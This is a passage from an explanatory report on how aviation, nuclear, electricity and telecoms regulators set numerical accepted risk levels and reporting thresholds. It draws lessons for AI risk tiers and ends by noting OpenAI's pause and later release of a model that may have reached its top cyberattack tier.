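None of this produces a failure probability. Level A does not mean that the software will fail less than once in a billion hours, and engineers do not enter such a figure in the fault tree. An aircraft can therefore have a calculated one-in-a-billion probability of catastrophic hardware failure, while its protection against software errors depends on the quality of the development process. DO-178C resembles many of the risk tiers for AI in this respect.

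### The Boeing 737 MAX

The calculations do not include a failure rate for pilots either, because the FAA considers it infeasible to put probabilities on crew errors. If the crew can recognise a failure and deal with it without an excessive workload, the manufacturer may assume that they will. This assumption can also put a failure in a lower severity class, because a problem is less severe if the crew can easily correct it.

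Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air gave false readings. These repeatedly triggered MCAS, a software function that adjusted the aircraft's tail to push the nose down, and the pilots eventually lost control.

Boeing classified an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, two classes below catastrophic. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had assumed pilots would recognise the problem and counteract it. Boeing tested this in a simulator by moving the tail as MCAS would, but did not simulate the sensor fault. The crews on the accident flights therefore faced effects of that fault that the test pilots had not, including a vibrating control column and warnings about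 airspeed and altitude. A 2020 investigation by a US House committee found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in an earlier simulator session and had judged the result catastrophic.

A major condition is allowed to happen 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one, usually needs less analysis, and is exempt from the ban on single failures. MCAS could therefore rely on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. This design would not have been allowed if Boeing had classified the condition as catastrophic. More accurate data on sensor failures would not have exposed the mistake, because Boeing had compared the risk with the wrong limit.

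Congress responded with a 2020 law on aircraft certification. The law called for manufacturers to document failure modes and pilots' response times more clearly, and the FAA's 2024 guidance implements this. Manufacturers should now also consider what happens if the crew responds late or not at all, and ask pilots and human factors specialists whether the expected response is realistic. EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* acknowledges that regulators sometimes accepted designs known to encourage pilot error because they expected training or procedures to compensate. The FAA's guidance makes such assumptions easier to challenge, but manufacturers still have no probability of crew error to put in a fault tree.

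### What made a number possible

Regulators could set a limit partly because aviation's long record gave them accident statistics to start from and component failure rates from service histories. The FAA also publishes standard probabilities for events outside a manufacturer's control, based largely on research it commissioned from the Netherlands Aerospace Centre. For example, a manufacturer may assume that a cargo compartment fire occurs on 4 in every 100 million flights.

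Even these records leave considerable uncertainty. The FAA lists an older figure of 1 in 100,000 for flights on which an aircraft stalls and a newer one of 1 in 20 million, a 200-fold difference. Aviation copes with this because manufacturers add safety margins where data are poor, and experience in service later shows whether their assumptions were right.

The number also depends on a well-defined list of failures. Engineers know what each system is for and can usually work out what happens when it stops. Where they can't, the FAA does not require a probability. It exempts some emergency evacuation equipment from the limits because too many factors can lead to an evacuation, and requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. The outside events that manufacturers must consider exclude sabotage and similar deliberate acts, whereas many of the dangers in the AI tiers involve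 deliberate misuse.

A public authority then has to apply the limit. An airliner cannot enter service until a regulator has certified its design, and the manufacturer has to prove that the design is safe enough. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, compares aviation with the nuclear, food and pharmaceutical industries. It finds that government agencies in all four commonly define the acceptable level of risk and companies must show that they meet it, while AI companies mostly govern themselves. Certification can fail, as it did with the 737 MAX, but regulators were able to ground that aircraft worldwide until Boeing had changed the design.

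Regulators can set a risk limit for a new kind of aircraft without first collecting decades of accident data on it. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, EASA plans to apply the one-in-a-billion limit to electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas. These aircraft have very little service history, but engineers can divide them into functions and components and calculate how often combinations of those components will fail.

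## How did nuclear regulators decide what is tolerable?

Nuclear regulators settled on numerical levels of risk about 30 years after the first power reactors. They based most of these levels on dangers people already lived with, such as mining and road traffic. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted its safety goals in 1986, and Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) published its limits two years later, including a level above which it considered a risk intolerable. Neither country licenses a plant on these numbers alone.

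### Thirty years without a number

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required "adequate protection" of the public but left regulators to decide what that meant. Britain opened the Calder Hall power station in 1956, and the first full-scale US plant, at Shippingport, followed in 1957. US regulators had too little operating experience to estimate the probability of accidents, according to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. Instead they imagined certain severe accidents, made pessimistic assumptions about each, and required designs that could withstand them, but nobody calculated how much risk remained.

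In 1967 F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority proposed a maximum acceptable frequency for reactor accidents of each size. He measured size by how much radioactive iodine an accident released, and larger releases had to be rarer. The oldest commercial-scale reactors had then been running for only about ten years. Other proposals followed, including one from US regulatory staff in 1973 that a serious accident should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation.

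No one could check a whole plant against such a figure until 1975, when the Reactor Safety Study, commissioned by the US government, introduced a method for calculating the risk. Even then, regulators adopted no limit until an accident made them consider one. In March 1979, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Within two months, the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety recommended numerical goals. A presidential commission also told the NRC to explain its approach to safety more clearly.

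The committee drafted trial goals in 1980. The NRC then held two workshops with industry, universities and public interest groups, and published a proposal in 1982. It tried out a revised version for two years from 1983 and issued the final goals in August 1986, 19 years after Farmer's proposal and 11 years after the Reactor Safety Study. Besides a method, the NRC clearly needed a political reason to act and several years of consultation.

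Britain's limits originated in the public inquiry into plans for the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk so that Parliament and the public could debate them. HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988). The document received 24 sets of comments, and the commission that oversaw HSE agreed that the proposed levels were tolerable as long as strict regulation continued (Hansard, 1988). HSE revised the document in 1992 after an inquiry into a proposed plant at Hinkley Point.

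### Britain's three regions

HSE distinguished a tolerable risk from an acceptable one. People accept a risk if they are prepared to take it more or less as it is. They tolerate a risk if they live with it for the sake of some benefit, trust that somebody is controlling it, and expect that person to reduce it further where possible. This distinction produces three regions:

- **Unacceptable** (HSE also called it intolerable): the risk is too high to justify in any ordinary circumstances, whatever the benefit.
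- **Tolerable**: the operator may go ahead, but only if it has made the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.
- **Broadly acceptable**: the risk is so low that the regulator does not normally press for further improvements.

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which took over nuclear regulation from HSE, still uses this scheme. The table gives the scheme's boundaries as probabilities per year, taken from the consultation draft of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026).

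| Risk | Unacceptable above | Broadly acceptable below |
|---|---|---|
| Death of a worker, from all sources of risk in the framework | 1 in 1,000 (10^-3) | 1 in 1 million (10^-6) |
| Death of a member of the public, from all sources of risk in the framework | 1 in 10,000 (10^-4) | 1 in 1 million (10^-6) |
| Death of any one person, on or off the site, from radiation in accidents | 1 in 10,000 (10^-4) | 1 in 1 million (10^-6) |
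| Accidents at a site that kill 100 or more people through radiation | 1 in 100,000 (10^-5) | 1 in 10 million (10^-7) |

HSE set the limit for workers at 1 in 1,000, which it found was about the highest risk that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted. Only smaller groups such as divers, helicopter pilots and fishermen faced more. HSE decided that the limit should be at least ten times stricter for the public, who don't choose the risk and aren't paid for it. It did not derive the factor of ten from data, though it noted that the resulting limit happened to match the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. The lower boundary of 1 in a million was roughly the risk of being electrocuted at home, a risk that doesn't change how people behave.

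Michael Barnes, who led the Hinkley Point inquiry, wanted a limit of 1 in 100,000 for the public. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 as the maximum for any large industrial plant but adopted Barnes's figure as a benchmark for new nuclear power stations, partly because new stations could meet it.

Operators compare these limits with a plant's residual risk, whereas "intolerable absent safeguards" describes inherent risk. A reactor without emergency cooling or a containment building would be far into the unacceptable region, but the regulator judges the plant as built.

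The top region also allows exceptions. In *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024), ONR calls risks in this region unacceptable "unless there are exceptional circumstances". For instance, an old radioactive waste store may exceed the limit, but nobody can make it safe by switching it off. ONR will let an operator continue only if the operator can show that it has no reasonably practicable way to reduce the risk in the short term. ONR also expects a plan to reduce the risk as soon as possible. Otherwise, it considers closing the facility or restricting its operations.

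### As low as reasonably practicable

Most nuclear activities in Britain fall in the tolerable region, so the ALARP test has more practical effect than the limits. The law also requires operators to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable, even in the lowest region. Apart from some limits on radiation doses, the numbers are only guidance for ONR's inspectors.

Under this test, an operator must adopt a safety measure unless the money, time or trouble it takes is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Operators usually start with established good practice and ask whether they can reasonably do more. Some also put figures on the costs and benefits. Suppose an accident would cause £10 billion of harm, including the value placed on lives, and a modification would halve its probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000 a year for the plant's remaining 20 years. The expected benefit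 is £10 million. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the modification if it cost more than that, but the ALARP test would still require it unless the cost were grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

Neither the courts nor ONR has defined "gross" disproportion. For high risks, ONR starts from a factor of 10, which came from evidence to the Sizewell B inquiry. In the example, the operator would have to make the modification unless it cost more than about £100 million. The factor should be smaller where the risk is lower.

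Critics think the test has made nuclear power too expensive. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025), an independent group commissioned by the prime minister, reported complaints that companies and regulators interpreted "reasonably practicable" in ways that encouraged risk aversion and added cost and delay. Its final report, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, recommended that the government, rather than individual regulators, define the national standard for tolerable risk. The taskforce also proposed replacing gross disproportion with a test of what is proportionate, according to *A proportionate approach to health safety risk* by the law firm Burges Salmon, which had suggested essentially the same test to the taskforce.

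Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation* reports that the government is acting on all the recommendations and expects to complete the reforms by the end of 2027. Nearly 40 years after HSE published its limits, Britain is still arguing about who should set them and how much operators should spend to reduce risk below them.

### One death or many

The limits on a single person's risk can't show whether a plant might cause a disaster. Suppose 100,000 people live near a plant and each has a 1 in a million chance per year of dying because of it. This could mean an average of one death every ten years, or one accident every million years that kills all 100,000. Each person's risk is the same in both cases, but most people would consider the second much worse. HSE suggested that this is because a large accident also disrupts society and raises questions about who was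 responsible.

Regulators call the danger of such a disaster societal risk, and often show it as a curve on an F/N diagram, which plots how often accidents kill at least a given number of people. For example, a plant might have three possible accidents. One kills 10 people and happens once in 1,000 years, another kills 100 and happens once in 10,000 years, and the third kills 1,000 and happens once in 100,000 years. The last two both kill at least 100 people, so the frequency of accidents with at least 100 deaths is their sum, 1.1 in 10,000 per year.

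A regulator can draw a limit line on the same diagram and require the whole curve to stay below it. A line that allows accidents with ten times as many deaths to happen one-tenth as often gives every death the same weight. A steeper line is stricter about large disasters. In 1980, the NRC's advisory committee suggested a similar approach, raising the number of early deaths in an accident to the power of 1.2, so that 100 early deaths would count as about 250. The NRC did not include this in its final goals.

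HSE compared nuclear power with other large dangers. Its survey of the industrial plants on Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary, had led to improvements that cut the calculated chance of an accident with more than 1,500 casualties to about 1 in 5,000 a year. The designers of the Thames Barrier had to keep the chance of a tide overtopping it below 1 in 1,000 a year. From these cases HSE concluded that society would tolerate a chance of at most about 1 in 1,000 a year for a major disaster it could hardly avoid, and that people might reasonably demand a lower figure for nuclear power, which they could choose to do without.

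In 1988 HSE suggested a limit of one considerable accident in 10,000 years for a whole programme of modern reactors. It dropped this in 1992 in favour of a limit for each plant, because nobody knew how many reactors companies would build or how safe future designs would be. ONR now applies a site-by-site limit of 1 in 100,000 a year for accidents that cause 100 or more deaths, including later deaths from cancer. The total national risk can therefore rise with each new site.

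This fixes only one point on the curve, because an accident that kills 100,000 people falls under the same limit as one that kills 100. ONR also has a stepped scale of radiation doses that resembles Farmer's criterion. For people off the site, the upper limit on accident frequency falls tenfold each time the dose rises tenfold. The limit is once a year for doses of 0.1 to 1 millisievert, less than most people receive each year from natural sources, and once in 10,000 years for doses above 1,000 millisieverts, which can cause radiation sickness.

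### The US safety goals

The NRC's 1986 policy has two goals in words. Nuclear plants should add no significant risk to the life and health of any individual, and the risk to society should be no significant addition to other risks and comparable to or less than that of other ways of generating electricity. Two numerical objectives support them:

- For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents.
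- For the population within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes of cancer.

The NRC chose 0.1% because it was low enough that neighbours should have no special concern about the plant. Guidance for new reactor designs translates the objectives into annual risks of 5 in 10 million for prompt death and 2 in a million for fatal cancer. The cancer figure is 50 times lower than Britain's upper limit for the public, but it describes how safe plants ought to be, whereas the British limit is the highest risk a regulator should normally allow.

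Although one of the goals concerns society, both objectives measure the risk to individuals. The advisory committee pointed out in 1985 that the cancer objective did not depend on how many people were affected. A plant near a city could therefore meet it as easily as a rural one, even though an accident near the city might kill many more people.

The objectives are hard to apply directly because the number of deaths depends on the weather, the population and how quickly people evacuate, so in practice the NRC relies on simpler measures. In 1990 it endorsed a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year) as a "very useful subsidiary benchmark". It had included this figure in its 1982 and 1983 drafts but left it out of the final policy. An industry group had proposed the figure in 1981, arguing that the country's reactors should not have an accident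 as serious as Three Mile Island more than once in several decades.

The NRC had more difficulty with releases of radioactivity. Its 1986 policy suggested that a "large release" should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but did not define the term. Staff tried for several years to define it, but concluded in 1993 that any definition would make the guideline far stricter than the health objectives it was meant to represent, and the NRC abandoned the attempt. In 1997 its staff instead proposed a frequency of once in 100,000 reactor-years for a large *early* release, one that happens before people nearby can evacuate. They had worked back from existing risk assessments to find the frequency that would meet the objective for prompt deaths.

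The NRC decided in 1990 that the uncertainties were too great to use numerical objectives as licensing requirements. US plants must follow detailed rules on design and operation, and the NRC uses its numerical goals mainly to judge whether those rules are strict enough. It also uses figures for core damage and early release when an operator asks to change its plant or procedures. Behrens and Özcan nevertheless describe core damage below 1 in 10,000 and large releases below 1 in a million as levels that US operators must demonstrate.

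### Calculating the chance of a meltdown

The Reactor Safety Study introduced a method called probabilistic risk assessment. Analysts list the events that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe or a power cut, and estimate how often each occurs. For each event, they draw an event tree, which branches wherever a safety system either works or fails. They often calculate the probability of each failure with a fault tree, as aviation engineers do.

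Suppose a plant loses its outside electricity supply once every 20 years. Its emergency generators fail to start 1 time in 100. If they fail, a steam-driven pump can cool the reactor until the power returns, but the pump fails 1 time in 10. If the core then melts, the containment building has a 1 in 10 chance of failing. The numbers are invented, but the NRC has used the last one as an objective for new designs.

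| What happens after the power cut | Calculation | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|
| Generators start | 0.05 × 0.99 | About 1 in 20 |
| Generators fail, pump works | 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.9 | About 1 in 2,200 |
| Both fail and the core melts, containment holds | 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.9 | About 1 in 22,000 |
| Both fail and the core melts, containment fails | 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 | 1 in 200,000 |

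The last two rows add up to a core damage frequency of 1 in 20,000 per year. Analysts repeat this for every starting event and add the results to get the total for the plant. They can then estimate how much radioactivity each accident would release, where the wind would carry it and how many people would die.

As with aircraft, the calculation can be wrong if failures share a common cause. If a flood that happens once in 2,000 years would cut off the outside supply and also disable the generators and the pump, it would add 1 in 2,000 a year to the core damage frequency, ten times the figure from the event tree. An analyst who left out the flood would underestimate the core damage frequency by a factor of 11.

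People can also defeat several safety systems at once. At Three Mile Island the operators misread their instruments and turned off the emergency cooling, and at Chernobyl in 1986 they disabled one protection after another to run a test. HSE thought analysts could estimate slips and lapses reasonably well, but not mistakes from misunderstanding the state of the plant, because there were too few examples. It judged that in a well-designed system such factors would raise the probability of a large release less than tenfold. In 1988 it therefore estimated that probability for a modern reactor at between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 a year.

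Regulators leave deliberate attacks out of their risk calculations. The NRC excluded sabotage from its safety goals in 1983 because it had no basis for measuring the risk. ONR likewise judges security qualitatively, because an intelligent adversary plans around the defences.

### Predictions and accidents

The Reactor Safety Study used two US plants to estimate the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. A review group commissioned by the NRC concluded in 1978 that the method was sound but the study had greatly understated its uncertainties. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979, two months before the Three Mile Island accident.

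The world's power reactors have operated for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. In that time, three major accidents have melted or destroyed five cores: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima in Japan in 2011. That is about one accident in 7,000 reactor-years, or one damaged core in 4,000. Counting accidents is fairer for a statistical test, because the same earthquake and tsunami caused all three Fukushima failures. Including partial melts in small early reactors would raise both rates.

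If every reactor had exactly met the US benchmark of 1 in 10,000, the expected number of accidents would have been two, with about a one-in-three chance of three or more. The record is therefore compatible with the benchmark. It is much harder to reconcile with the lower figures that designers often calculate. At 1 in 100,000, the chance of three or more accidents would have been about 1 in 900.

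The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), a US advocacy group, criticised the calculations for individual plants. Watts Bar and Sequoyah in Tennessee have the same design and owner, yet Watts Bar's calculated risk was originally about 13 times higher, and only twice as high after recalculation. The group also argued that a backup shutdown system in reactors designed by General Electric had proved much less reliable in practice than in the risk assessments. Since recalculation can change the ratio between two plants' risks more than sixfold, it means very little for a calculated risk to be slightly above or below a limit.

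Regulators have partly accepted such criticism. The NRC's advisory committee acknowledged "a fundamental inability to accurately predict and calculate precise values of risk" in 1987, but argued that staff would make more consistent decisions with the goals than without them. It wanted regulators to use safety margins to allow for the errors. Both countries also require several independent layers of protection, so that people remain reasonably safe if an estimate is wrong.

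Another reply is that the worldwide record combines very different reactors. HSE argued that operators could not easily have defeated a British plant's protections as they did at Chernobyl, because so many conditions would shut the reactor down automatically. This is a good reason not to apply Chernobyl's record to other designs, but it is less convincing for the other two accidents. Three Mile Island was an American plant, and the Fukushima reactors were of an American design also used in the US.

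Fukushima also exposed a gap in the US goals, whose numerical objectives count only deaths. The accident forced more than 100,000 people from their homes and contaminated a large area. NRC staff had noticed this gap in 1997, citing Chernobyl, and in 2012 they gave the commissioners the option of exploring a separate policy on damage to property and land. Most of the advisory committee supported that option, but in 2013 the commissioners chose to update their guidance on costs and benefits instead. A US reactor could therefore still meet both health objectives even if an accident there would leave a whole district uninhabitable.

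## What levels do electricity and telecoms networks use?

Aviation and nuclear regulators limit how often accidents may kill people. Electricity and telecoms regulators deal mostly with service interruptions, which usually cause lost time and money rather than deaths. Electricity planners have a numerical limit for one cause of interruptions, a shortage of power stations, and European governments derive it from the cost of an interruption. In telecoms, the best-known official numbers only determine which outages operators must report.

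### Loss-of-load expectation

No country can afford enough power stations to rule out a shortage, because several could break down on the same cold, windless evening. Planners therefore decide how much shortage to accept. They usually express this as loss-of-load expectation (LOLE), the long-run average number of hours per year in which supply would fall short of demand.

To estimate the LOLE, analysts simulate a future year many times with different weather and breakdowns. Suppose supply is always sufficient in 950 of 1,000 simulations and falls short for 60 hours in each of the other 50. The shortages total 3,000 hours over 1,000 simulated years, so the LOLE is three hours per year, even though most years have no shortage.

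Planners can also look at the spare capacity they expect at peak demand. The UK government's *Reliability Standard Methodology* (2013) rejected this measure as the basis for a standard because it is only an average, and the actual margin varies more around that average as wind power grows. But LOLE counts an hour in which supply is 1% short the same as an hour in which it is 20% short.

An hour of lost load is also much milder than an hour of national blackout. The British grid operator can first lower the voltage, ask power stations for their maximum output and import emergency power. It disconnects customers only if these measures are not enough. If a shortage forced the operator to disconnect 2% of demand for three hours, the average customer would lose less than four minutes of electricity.

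Grid planners in North America have long used a different convention, "one day in ten years". They usually take this to allow one day with a shortage, however brief, every ten years. If a typical shortage lasted three hours, that would average 0.3 hours per year, a tenth of the British standard. Some people instead read the convention as 24 hours of shortage in ten years, or 2.4 hours per year, which is eight times as much. It began as an engineering rule of thumb, without a calculation of how much reliability customers would want to pay for.

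### Three hours a year

European governments compare the cost of an extra power station with the harm it would prevent, using two figures. The cost of new entry (CONE) is the yearly cost of adding one megawatt of capacity. The value of lost load (VoLL) is what customers lose for each megawatt-hour they need but do not get.

An extra megawatt helps only during a shortage. If there are three hours of shortage in an average year, it supplies three megawatt-hours that customers would otherwise have gone without. Its yearly benefit is therefore LOLE × VoLL. Each new power station reduces the hours of shortage, so the next one is worth less. It makes sense to keep building until the benefit has fallen to the cost, which happens when:

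LOLE = CONE ÷ VoLL

For Great Britain, the UK government estimated the cost at £47,180 per megawatt per year and the value of lost load at £16,950 per megawatt-hour:

£47,180 ÷ £16,950 = 2.78 hours per year

Another megawatt would save customers £84,750 if there were five hours of shortage per year, which would make it worth building, but £16,950 if there were one hour, little more than a third of its cost. Using slightly different inputs, the consultation draft of the UK government's *Reliability Standard Methodology* (2013) calculated the break-even point as 2 hours, 47 minutes and 6 seconds of shortage per year. The government rounded this to three hours because the inputs were too uncertain to justify such precision.

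The cost estimate was for a gas turbine that would last 25 years and earn a 7.5% return. The value of lost load came from a survey in which the consultancy London Economics asked households and small businesses to choose between hypothetical outages and payments. Other reasonable inputs gave very different standards, in hours per year:

| Value of lost load per MWh | Low cost (£31,890 per MW) | Central cost (£47,180) | High cost (£66,210) |
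|---|---|---|---|
| £35,490 (small businesses) | 0.90 | 1.33 | 1.87 |
| £16,950 (weighted average) | 1.88 | 2.78 | 3.91 |
| £10,290 (households) | 3.10 | 4.59 | 6.43 |

The estimate also depends on how the survey question is worded. People wanted more money to accept an outage than they would pay to avoid one, and the UK government used the higher figures. EU law defines the value of lost load by what customers would pay, as explained in the SEM Committee's paper on the Irish market, *Calculation of a single Value of Lost Load within the SEM*. *Security of EU electricity supply* (2024), a report by ACER, the EU agency for cooperation between energy regulators, found that the choice of survey method alone could change the estimate fivefold. With the British cost figure, dividing the value of lost load by five would raise the standard from about 3 hours to 14.

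ACER approved a common European method in 2020, but Kapeller, Kulawik and colleagues (2026) found substantial deviations from it in the 13 EU countries they examined. According to the Danish Energy Agency's *Fastsættelse af pålidelighedsstandard i Danmark*, the member state or an authority it designates sets the reliability standard after the national regulator proposes one. The industry association Eurelectric, in *ENTSO-E Proposal for VoLL, CONE and RS Methodology* (2020), wanted the rules to distinguish clearly between the calculated target and the standard a government chooses.

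### How Britain uses its standard

The three-hour standard has been in British regulations since 2014. The government uses it to decide how much capacity to buy at auctions held four years and one year ahead. The regulations only require the minister to "take into account" the standard, and ministers have bought more capacity than it implies.

An independent panel reviews these purchases each year. In the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Panel of Technical Experts Report on the NESO Electricity Capacity Report 2026* (2026), it urged the government to reconsider the standard. The estimates of the cost of capacity and the value of lost load are both more than ten years old. The grid operator, NESO, added a "risk premium" of 0.4 gigawatts to its recommendation for 2027/28 to keep reliability at the level ministers had previously accepted. Britain therefore works to an unwritten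 standard that is stricter than three hours.

The panel also noticed an inconsistency in the calculation. British rules count an hour as lost load as soon as the operator has to take emergency measures, but the value of lost load is the cost of disconnecting people. ACER starts counting at disconnection, so three hours in Britain is a stricter standard than three hours under the European definition.

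NESO has reason to be cautious, because a blackout would damage its reputation and it doesn't pay for surplus power stations. The panel therefore assumes some bias, though it has no evidence that NESO has substantially exploited its position. AI developers have nearly the opposite incentive, because they earn money from releasing a model and other people would bear most of the harm if it contributed to a disaster.

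Meeting the standard also does little to prevent the outages that people experience. The average total disconnection time across the EU in 2024 was 1 hour 45 minutes, none of it due to inadequate supply, according to ACER's *Strengthening EU security of supply* (2025). ACER's *Security of EU electricity supply* (2025) gives an average of 1 hour 23 minutes when the figures are weighted by population, which is closer to what a typical customer experiences. Network faults, such as damaged lines, can cut people off even when there is plenty of generating capacity. The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, for example, began with excessive voltage. LOLE is an accepted level for one cause of interruptions, and Europe's supply is currently well within it.

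### Five minutes a year

Telecoms engineers measure reliability as availability, the share of time a system works. Their best-known target is 99.999%, or "five nines", which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. A target of 99.99% allows 53 minutes, and 99.9% allows almost nine hours.

Five nines is mainly a target for equipment and for services sold under contract, where a supplier that misses it may owe the customer a refund. It is much harder to achieve for a whole connection. If a call passes through ten devices that each meet the target but fail at different times, the caller can expect about 53 minutes of downtime per year. Operators install backup equipment and alternative routes to reduce this.

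Neither the main US rules on outages nor the EU's telecoms security rules require five nines. Some regulators elsewhere limit downtime, but much less strictly. India's 2009 quality rules, for instance, allowed mobile operators' base stations to be out of service up to 2% of the time, or more than seven days a year.

European users do not get five nines in practice either. *Telecom Security Incidents 2024*, a report for the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA (Naydenov, Rodrigues Carvalho and Taurins, 2025), gives a total of 1,743 million user-hours lost in the major incidents that national authorities reported (the number of users affected multiplied by the hours each incident lasted). The EU has about 450 million people, so this is nearly four hours per person. Even if each person counted as four users because they had several services, the average would be about an hour, more than ten times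 what five nines allows.

### When operators must report an outage

Telecoms regulators use similar arithmetic to decide which outages must be reported. Since 2004, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has generally treated an outage as reportable if it lasts at least 30 minutes and potentially affects at least 900,000 user-minutes, which is the number of users multiplied by the outage's length in minutes (Federal Register, 2004). A 30-minute outage qualifies if it could affect 30,000 users, and an hour-long outage qualifies if it could affect 15,000. Smaller outages can also be reportable if they might affect emergency calls.

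The operator must notify the FCC within 120 minutes of determining that an outage is reportable. It must then file an initial report within three days and a final one within 30 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cellular Network Outage Reporting and Restoration During Disasters* (2025). FCC staff use the reports to find trends and promote better practices. They treat the reports as confidential, so customers cannot use them to compare operators.

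ENISA's thresholds apply at a later stage, when national authorities send it a yearly summary. Dekker and Vytogianni (2021), in *Technical Guideline on Incident Reporting under the EECC*, ask them to include any outage of at least 1 million user-hours, apart from those that last less than an hour or affect fewer than 25,000 connections. So that small countries' outages count too, they also include any outage that affects a large enough share of a service's national users for long enough:

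| Outage lasts more than | Share of users affected is more than |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 15% |
| 2 hours | 10% |
| 4 hours | 5% |
| 6 hours | 2% |
| 8 hours | 1% |

Dekker and Vytogianni recognise that a small outage can be very serious, so they add criteria without numbers. An outage may qualify if it cuts off the emergency number 112, happens on an election day or affects a prime minister.

EU law has since become less numerical for telecoms operators. On 18 October 2024, *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), known as NIS2, replaced the provisions behind ENISA's guideline. It defines a significant incident in words, such as one that causes "severe operational disruption" or considerable damage to other people. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) adds numerical thresholds for some digital services, but not for telecoms networks. Under Article 7, a cloud computing incident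 is significant if a service is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes. A partial failure counts if it lasts more than an hour and affects over 5% of the service's EU users or over 1 million of them, whichever is fewer.

### Does telecoms have an accepted level of risk?

Telecoms reporting thresholds do not set an accepted level of risk, although people sometimes list the sector with aviation and nuclear power as having one. The thresholds are the best candidates for such a level because they are official, numerical and known throughout the industry. But like California's figure of 50 deaths, they define how large an event must be to count, without limiting how often it may happen. They apply to harm that has already happened, so an operator that has ten outages of 2 million user-hours must simply report all ten.

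ENISA's threshold of 1 million user-hours, or 60 million user-minutes, is 67 times the FCC's. The thresholds differ because the FCC wants prompt reports from operators, while ENISA wants a summary of the largest incidents from governments. The difference does not mean that Europeans tolerate larger outages. Dekker and Vytogianni state that their thresholds are not a recommendation about which incidents are significant nationally.

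Authorities also change reporting thresholds for reasons unrelated to risk. Most EU countries have lowered theirs in recent years, according to Naydenov and colleagues, so operators must report smaller outages than before. The number of incidents reported to ENISA rose from 156 in 2023 to a record 188 in 2024, but the user-hours lost fell by more than half. Treating the threshold as a limit on acceptable risk would therefore make 2024 look like the worst year on record.

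A regulator can still use the reports to judge whether an operator is doing enough. Dekker and Vytogianni describe one approach in which the authority intervenes after large incidents, or when an operator has repeated serious ones. Telecoms has contractual targets, some national limits on downtime and a common way to measure outages, but no accepted risk level comparable to aviation's one in a billion.

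### What AI regulators could borrow

Measuring incidents by reach and duration would work for some AI failures. Suppose a faulty update causes a chatbot to give unsafe medical advice, and 500,000 people ask it for medical advice during the six hours before the developer corrects it. That is 3 million user-hours, which a regulator could compare with other incidents. The measure would work badly for misuse, because a model that helps one person make a biological weapon in an afternoon accounts for only a few user-hours. Regulators could list events that count whatever their size, as ENISA does for incidents affecting emergency calls.

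A reporting system can also include deliberate harm, which aviation and nuclear regulators leave out of their risk calculations. Malicious acts, including arson and cable theft, caused 15 of the telecoms incidents in 2024 and 184 million lost user-hours. ENISA could count these incidents after they happened, without having to predict what attackers would do.

The reasoning behind the electricity standard can be used to decide how much to spend on safety. Suppose a safeguard costs €10 million a year and would help prevent an incident that would do €5 billion of damage. The safeguard is worth its cost if it reduces the yearly probability of the incident by at least 0.2 percentage points, or 1 in 500. A developer or regulator using this method would have to state how much it thinks the harm would cost, which it does not have to do when it rates a risk as "moderate".

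Both numbers would be much harder to find for AI. Households know what a few hours without electricity are like, yet the value they put on avoiding an outage still varies with the wording of the survey question. The value of lost load also depends on how long an outage lasts, how severe it is and whether people have warning, as the British expert panel pointed out in its report to the UK government (2015). A survey is unlikely to produce a meaningful price for losing control of an AI system. Planners can also calculate how many hours of shortage another power station would prevent, but AI developers have no comparably reliable way to calculate how much a safeguard reduces the chance of a catastrophe.

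The larger difference from AI is that outages are frequent and easy to count. EU countries reported 1,930 major telecoms incidents to ENISA between 2012 and 2024, while the record of serious AI incidents is short and patchy. Regulators can therefore see within a few years whether a change has made networks more reliable.

Most outages are also reversible. A three-hour standard allows occasional shortages, which is reasonable because the power comes back. If the standard proves too lax, customers will have some extra hours of shortage before the government can buy more capacity at the next auction. But if the accepted risk level for AI is too lax and a developer publishes a dangerous model's weights as a result, the developer cannot recall the copies.

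## Where have developers drawn the line, and what happened when models reached it?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google define their top tiers mainly by what a model can do, without stating what probability of catastrophe they would accept. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra, then still in development, might have reached its top tier for cyberattacks. It paused part of the work, strengthened its safeguards and released the model four weeks later. By then its leaders had decided that the safeguards were sufficient, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's tests and protections.

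### What companies published after Seoul

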